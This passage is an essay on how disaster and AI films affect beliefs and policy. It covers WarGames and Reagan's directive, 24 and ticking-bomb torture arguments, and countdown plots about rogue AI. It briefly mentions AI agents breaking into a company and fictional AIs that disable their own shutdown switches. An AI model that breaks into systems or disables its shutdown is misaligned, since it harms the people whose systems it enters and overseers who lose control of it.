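Climate researchers have better evidence, from studying *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a disaster film in which the climate changes within days. Thomas Lowe and colleagues (2006) questioned British cinemagoers before and after they saw it. Afterwards, viewers were more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, but less inclined to believe that climate change would cause extreme events. They also had trouble telling which parts of the film were science. So a film can raise concern about a danger while making its worst form seem less likely, perhaps because viewers come to associate that form with special effects. If AI films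 work this way, they could make viewers more nervous about chatbots but less able to take an AI takeover seriously.

Stories usually have modest effects. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) pooled experiments on many kinds of stories. In the 37 that measured beliefs, with 7,376 participants, the average correlation between exposure to a story and agreement with it was 0.17. Roughly, if half of all people held a belief, about 58 in 100 of those exposed to the story would hold it, compared with about 42 in 100 of the others. That is a large effect for an evening's entertainment, but participants in such experiments usually answer questions soon after the story ends, and nobody knows how much of the effect lasts until the next election.

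No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have assigned people to watch an AI film and then measured their views on AI policy. Polls from those years cannot show how much of people's worry about AI came from films rather than the news. By September 2026, for example, anyone who followed the news had heard that AI agents had broken into a real company.

### Whether viewers expect a last chance

No published study seems to have asked whether countdown films make people expect a warning and a last chance. An inexpensive experiment could test this by showing two groups the same AI thriller with different endings. In one ending, the hero stops the machine in the final second, and in the other, she reaches the switch and learns that it stopped working a year ago. Both groups would then estimate the number of months between the first clear sign of a real AI catastrophe and the point of no return,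 and say whether a government could safely wait for that sign before acting. If the effect were about as large as Braddock and Dillard's average, roughly 135 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

The closest existing experiment is about torture. Each season of the television series *24* covers a single day, a digital clock ticks on the screen, and the agent Jack Bauer often tortures people to find out where the bomb is. Erin Kearns and Joseph Young (2018) used scenes from the series to test whether its viewers learn that torture works. They randomly assigned 150 participants to see torture produce the information, see it fail, or, as a control, see no torture. They measured support for torture before and after.

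Only the people who saw torture work increased their stated support for it. In both groups that saw torture, more people were willing to sign a petition about it than in the control group, so just seeing torture dramatised seems to have moved people to act.

With about 50 people in each group, a simple comparison between two groups would reliably detect only a fairly large difference, a little over half a standard deviation. Asking the same people twice makes the design more sensitive, but it is still one small experiment. It is nevertheless very relevant here because the scenes differed in whether the desperate measure works in time, which countdown plots hold fixed. Viewers who saw it work apparently took that as information about the world. It would be a little surprising if they learned this about interrogation but nothing comparable about switches, passwords and Poison Pills.

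People can pick up false facts from a film even when they know that films are unreliable. Andrew Butler and colleagues (2009) had students read accurate texts about historical events and watch clips from popular films about the same events. Where a clip contradicted the text, students often remembered the film's version. A general warning that popular films contain errors did not prevent this, but a warning about the particular error greatly reduced it. So telling an audience that *The Final Reckoning* is only a film would probably achieve little, while explaining that a real system would have no reason to announce its plans three days ahead might do more.

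### Reagan and Biden at Camp David

Effects on policy are harder to study than effects on viewers, because researchers can't randomly assign policymakers to watch a film. In the two well-known cases, a US president saw the film at Camp David, the presidential country retreat.

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday he met his senior advisers and sixteen members of Congress to discuss a new nuclear missile and arms talks with the Soviet Union. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, Reagan put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the plot at length while some of the legislators suppressed smiles. Then he asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey returned a week later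 and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think."

Fifteen months after that, on 17 September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), the first presidential directive on computer security. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, wrote that the film "directly influenced" American policy on cyberattacks. His best evidence is that Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defence who answered Reagan's question for Vessey's staff, later took charge of drafting the directive.

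The documents from the time are less definite. A CIA copy of an early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), has an official's note attached, dated 7 September 1983. The official explains that a National Security Council staff member had convened a small group to rewrite President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, supplied a draft. The official does not mention the film or Reagan's question.

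It does contain one detail that fits Kaplan's account, as the official points out that the new draft covers computers as well as telephone lines and that this significantly changes the scope of the old policy. Computers were therefore added within three months of Reagan's question, but they could have been added for other reasons. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network. The Pentagon had ordered the NSA to set up a computer security centre while Carter was still president. In the summer of 1983 the press also gave heavy coverage to the 414s, young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into a computer at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

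Congress was also looking at computer security, which offers another explanation for the directive. In testimony about the directive, the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cited a House subcommittee's report on the subject from April 1984, five months before Reagan signed. But this explanation also involves the film, because the subcommittee's chairman, Dan Glickman, had opened a hearing in September 1983 by playing about four minutes of *WarGames*.

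The final text, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), names foreign governments, terrorists and criminals as the threat. The published version, which omits at least one passage, does not mention the film.

Selection is also a problem. The Reagan Library's list of films the Reagans watched has 19 entries between 16 July and 11 December 1982 alone, including *Rocky III* and *Dead Men Don't Wear Plaid*. A president who sees that many films will sometimes see one shortly before he signs something on the same subject, and historians will remember that film and forget the others. Reagan's question is stronger evidence of the film's influence than timing alone, because several people heard him ask it and an official answered it. The film most likely gave an existing worry higher priority. Nobody can now establish whether the directive would have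 come without it, perhaps a year later or in a weaker form.

Reagan wanted to know whether an outsider could break into the military's computers, as in *WarGames*, and the directive dealt with break-ins and eavesdropping. He did not ask about the film's automated silos or how little time the war room had left, and the countdown seems to have had no effect on the policy.

The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden is weaker. On 30 October 2023, the day he signed an executive order on AI, the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which an AI sinks a submarine, one weekend at Camp David. The source, deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, had watched it with him and said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, the film would have given him "plenty more to worry about".

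Reed's remark supports the claim that the film worried the president, or at least did not calm him. But Reed did not say that the film prompted the order, and the dates make that unlikely. Biden had joined a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies in May 2023. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July, and nine days later the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies and said that it was already preparing an executive order. Reed also described Biden's reactions to demonstrations of voice cloning and of fake images of himself, which are closer to what the order contained.

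The order required companies to report safety tests of their largest models to the government, and told agencies to write standards within a fixed number of days. It contained no plan for a rogue AI with a three-day deadline. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Reagan saw another film that autumn, and its effect on him is better documented. *The Day After* is a television drama about Kansas before and after a nuclear war, in which nobody is rescued. After watching it in October 1983, he wrote in his diary that it was very effective and left him "greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of nuclear missiles, but by then the Soviet Union had a new leader and much else had changed.

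### The ticking bomb

The countdown itself does seem to have influenced officials in one area, torture. In 2006 Brigadier General Patrick Finnegan, the dean of the military academy at West Point, went to California to ask the makers of *24* to stop showing torture as effective. Jane Mayer reported in *The New Yorker* (2007) that he was having trouble persuading cadets that torture was wrong when the show's hero, Jack Bauer, kept saving the country with it. Diane Beaver, a military lawyer at Guantánamo Bay, told the barrister Philippe Sands that Bauer had given people there "lots of ideas". In 2007 the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia asked a conference in Ottawa whether any jury would convict Bauer.

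These are anecdotes, and the interrogators had orders and legal memos as well as the example of a television series. Still, they are closer to the third claim than anything in the presidential cases, because the cadets and lawyers took from the series a plot structure in which time is short, the interrogators have the right man, and he will talk.

Philosophers were using that structure in arguments before *24* existed. The ticking-bomb argument starts from an imagined case in which the police have caught a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. The bomb will go off soon and kill thousands, and only torture will make him reveal where it is. Most people reluctantly agree that torture would be permissible in this case. Proponents conclude that torture is not always wrong, and that governments should therefore be allowed to use it in some real cases.

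In his 1978 article *Torture*, Henry Shue considered a ticking-bomb case with a nuclear device in Paris and admitted he could not deny that torture would be permissible there. He argued that nothing followed for real policy, because "artificial cases make bad ethics". His *Torture in Dreamland* (2006) explains the problem with the example in more detail. The example is idealised, meaning that it adds convenient features that reality lacks, such as certainty that this is the right man and that he will tell the truth promptly. It is also abstract, meaning that it leaves out inconvenient features of reality, such as the organisation that must train torturers and keep them in practice, and which will not disband after one case.

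David Luban made a similar case in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005). He thought the story was misleading because it treats as certain what officials never know. Suppose they are 80 percent sure that there is a bomb, 50 percent sure that they have the right man, and think that torture has a 25 percent chance of getting the truth out of him in time. The chance that torturing him saves anyone is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10 percent, so nine times out of ten they would torture someone without saving anyone.

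A defender of torture can answer that a 10 percent chance is enough when 100,000 lives are at stake. Luban replies that this reasoning has no stopping point. If a 10 percent chance justifies torturing one suspect, it also justifies torturing ten suspects when only one of them knows the answer. It could also justify torturing a terrorist's child, since he might talk to save the child even if he would not talk to save himself. Agreeing to torture under perfect conditions therefore commits a person to many other terrible acts under ordinary conditions.

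### How far the criticism fits AI films

An AI countdown plot has the same convenient features. The characters know what the danger is, when it will strike, and what will stop it. Shue's idealisation covers the clock on the wall and the drive that traps the Entity. His abstraction covers what the films leave out, such as rival experts, false alarms, and companies that lose money when someone shuts down an AI. Luban's multiplication also applies. If each of the four assumptions behind countdown plots had a 70 percent chance of being true in a real AI crisis, and the four were independent, all of them would hold in about 24 percent of crises. They are probably not independent, but a government that relies on the film's version of events needs all four to be true.

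The comparison fails in a few places, first because a film is not an argument. Viewers of *WarGames* don't consciously conclude that the real NORAD can safely wait until 5.3 minutes remain. If they draw that conclusion without noticing, it is harder to refute than a philosopher's example, and it is also harder to prove that they have drawn it.

The larger difference is in what people should do without certainty. Torture is so bad that it needs an extraordinary justification. The ticking-bomb example provides one only if the danger is certain, so without that certainty the right response is to refrain. Most precautions against AI accidents are not bad in themselves, and a company doesn't need a known deadline to justify testing its automatic shutdown or training more inspectors. An unknown deadline usually strengthens the case for such work. Shue and Luban's criticism of the example therefore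 also applies to AI films, but the practical conclusion is nearly the opposite.

The ticking-bomb argument returns in its original form when leaders use a countdown to justify drastic measures. Suppose a president announces that a rogue AI will seize the power grid in three days, and that he must therefore rule by decree or bomb another country's data centres. The public should ask everything Luban would ask, including how the president knows that there is a rogue AI, that it is in those buildings, that three days is right, and that bombing will work. The heroes of countdown films constantly break rules, and audiences forgive them because time is short. David Lightman escapes from federal custody, and Ethan Hunt disobeys nearly everyone he works for.

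Luban's worry about numbers also applies to people who take AI risk very seriously. If a catastrophe would kill everybody, then even a small probability of it, multiplied by eight billion lives, seems to outweigh almost any harm done to prevent it. People who reject that reasoning about torture should at least hesitate to accept it here. The usual response is to rule out some acts regardless of the calculation, and to focus on measures that would be tolerable if the fear turned out to be mistaken.

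### Fictional evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky complained that discussions of AI kept starting from *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. People who mention these films know they are fiction but still use them as though they were historical cases that might recur. A writer chooses what happens in a film, so treating its events as history invites the good-story bias that Bostrom described.

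Yudkowsky thought *The Terminator* distorted the thinking even of people who disagree with it. Once somebody has asked whether AI will be like the film, others start from the film and adjust, and psychologists have found that people adjust too little. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The typical answers were 25 percent after the low number and 45 percent after the high one, though participants had seen the number come from a wheel. On this view, a sceptic who says that a real AI would give less warning than Skynet is still starting from Skynet. It is better to start from what is known about the systems and ask what they might do.

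In the Christian Science Monitor's *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction can inspire change*, Parkes, who wrote *WarGames* with Lawrence Lasker, called the film the "grand daddy" of cases in which fiction affected policy. He had not known about the directive until Kaplan interviewed him for the book, more than thirty years after the film came out. He was also pleased that the film and his later *Sneakers* had drawn people into careers in computer security.

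The case for fiction is stronger because Ware's plain warning had achieved so little. When he wrote his paper in 1967, the Pentagon was about to build the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The project's chief scientist, Lawrence Roberts, begged his superior not to burden it with a security requirement, which he said would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to fly fifty miles with twenty passengers. The network went ahead without security, and later engineers built on it.

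In 1980 Parkes and Lasker, the screenwriters of *WarGames*, worried that their plot was implausible because they assumed a military computer would have no connection to public telephone lines. Lasker lived a few blocks from RAND, so he called its press office, which sent them to Ware, who had helped design the software at NORAD. He told them that the computer was supposed to be closed, but that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a line open. The screenwriters kept their plot, and in June 1983 Ware's warning finally reached President Reagan through the film.

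This is consistent with Yudkowsky's objection, because Reagan used the film only as a reason to ask a question, which somebody who knew the subject then checked. Ware, Latham and the NSA already had the evidence about the security of military computers, and the film only prompted a powerful man to ask for it. It worked as well as it did because the screenwriters had consulted an expert on the point Reagan happened to ask about. If he had asked how long the country would have to stop a computer that was guessing the launch codes, the figure in the film was 5.3 minutes, which no expert had vouched for.

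Attention that comes from a story can also fade quickly. Reagan's directive, NSDD-145, put the NSA in charge of protecting computers throughout the country. Congress did not want a spy agency in that role and passed a law taking the power away. The subject then dropped out of high-level politics for about a dozen years. When intruders began breaking into government networks during Bill Clinton's presidency, senior officials were shocked by how vulnerable the country was. According to *Dark Territory*, they had either forgotten Reagan's directive or never heard of it.
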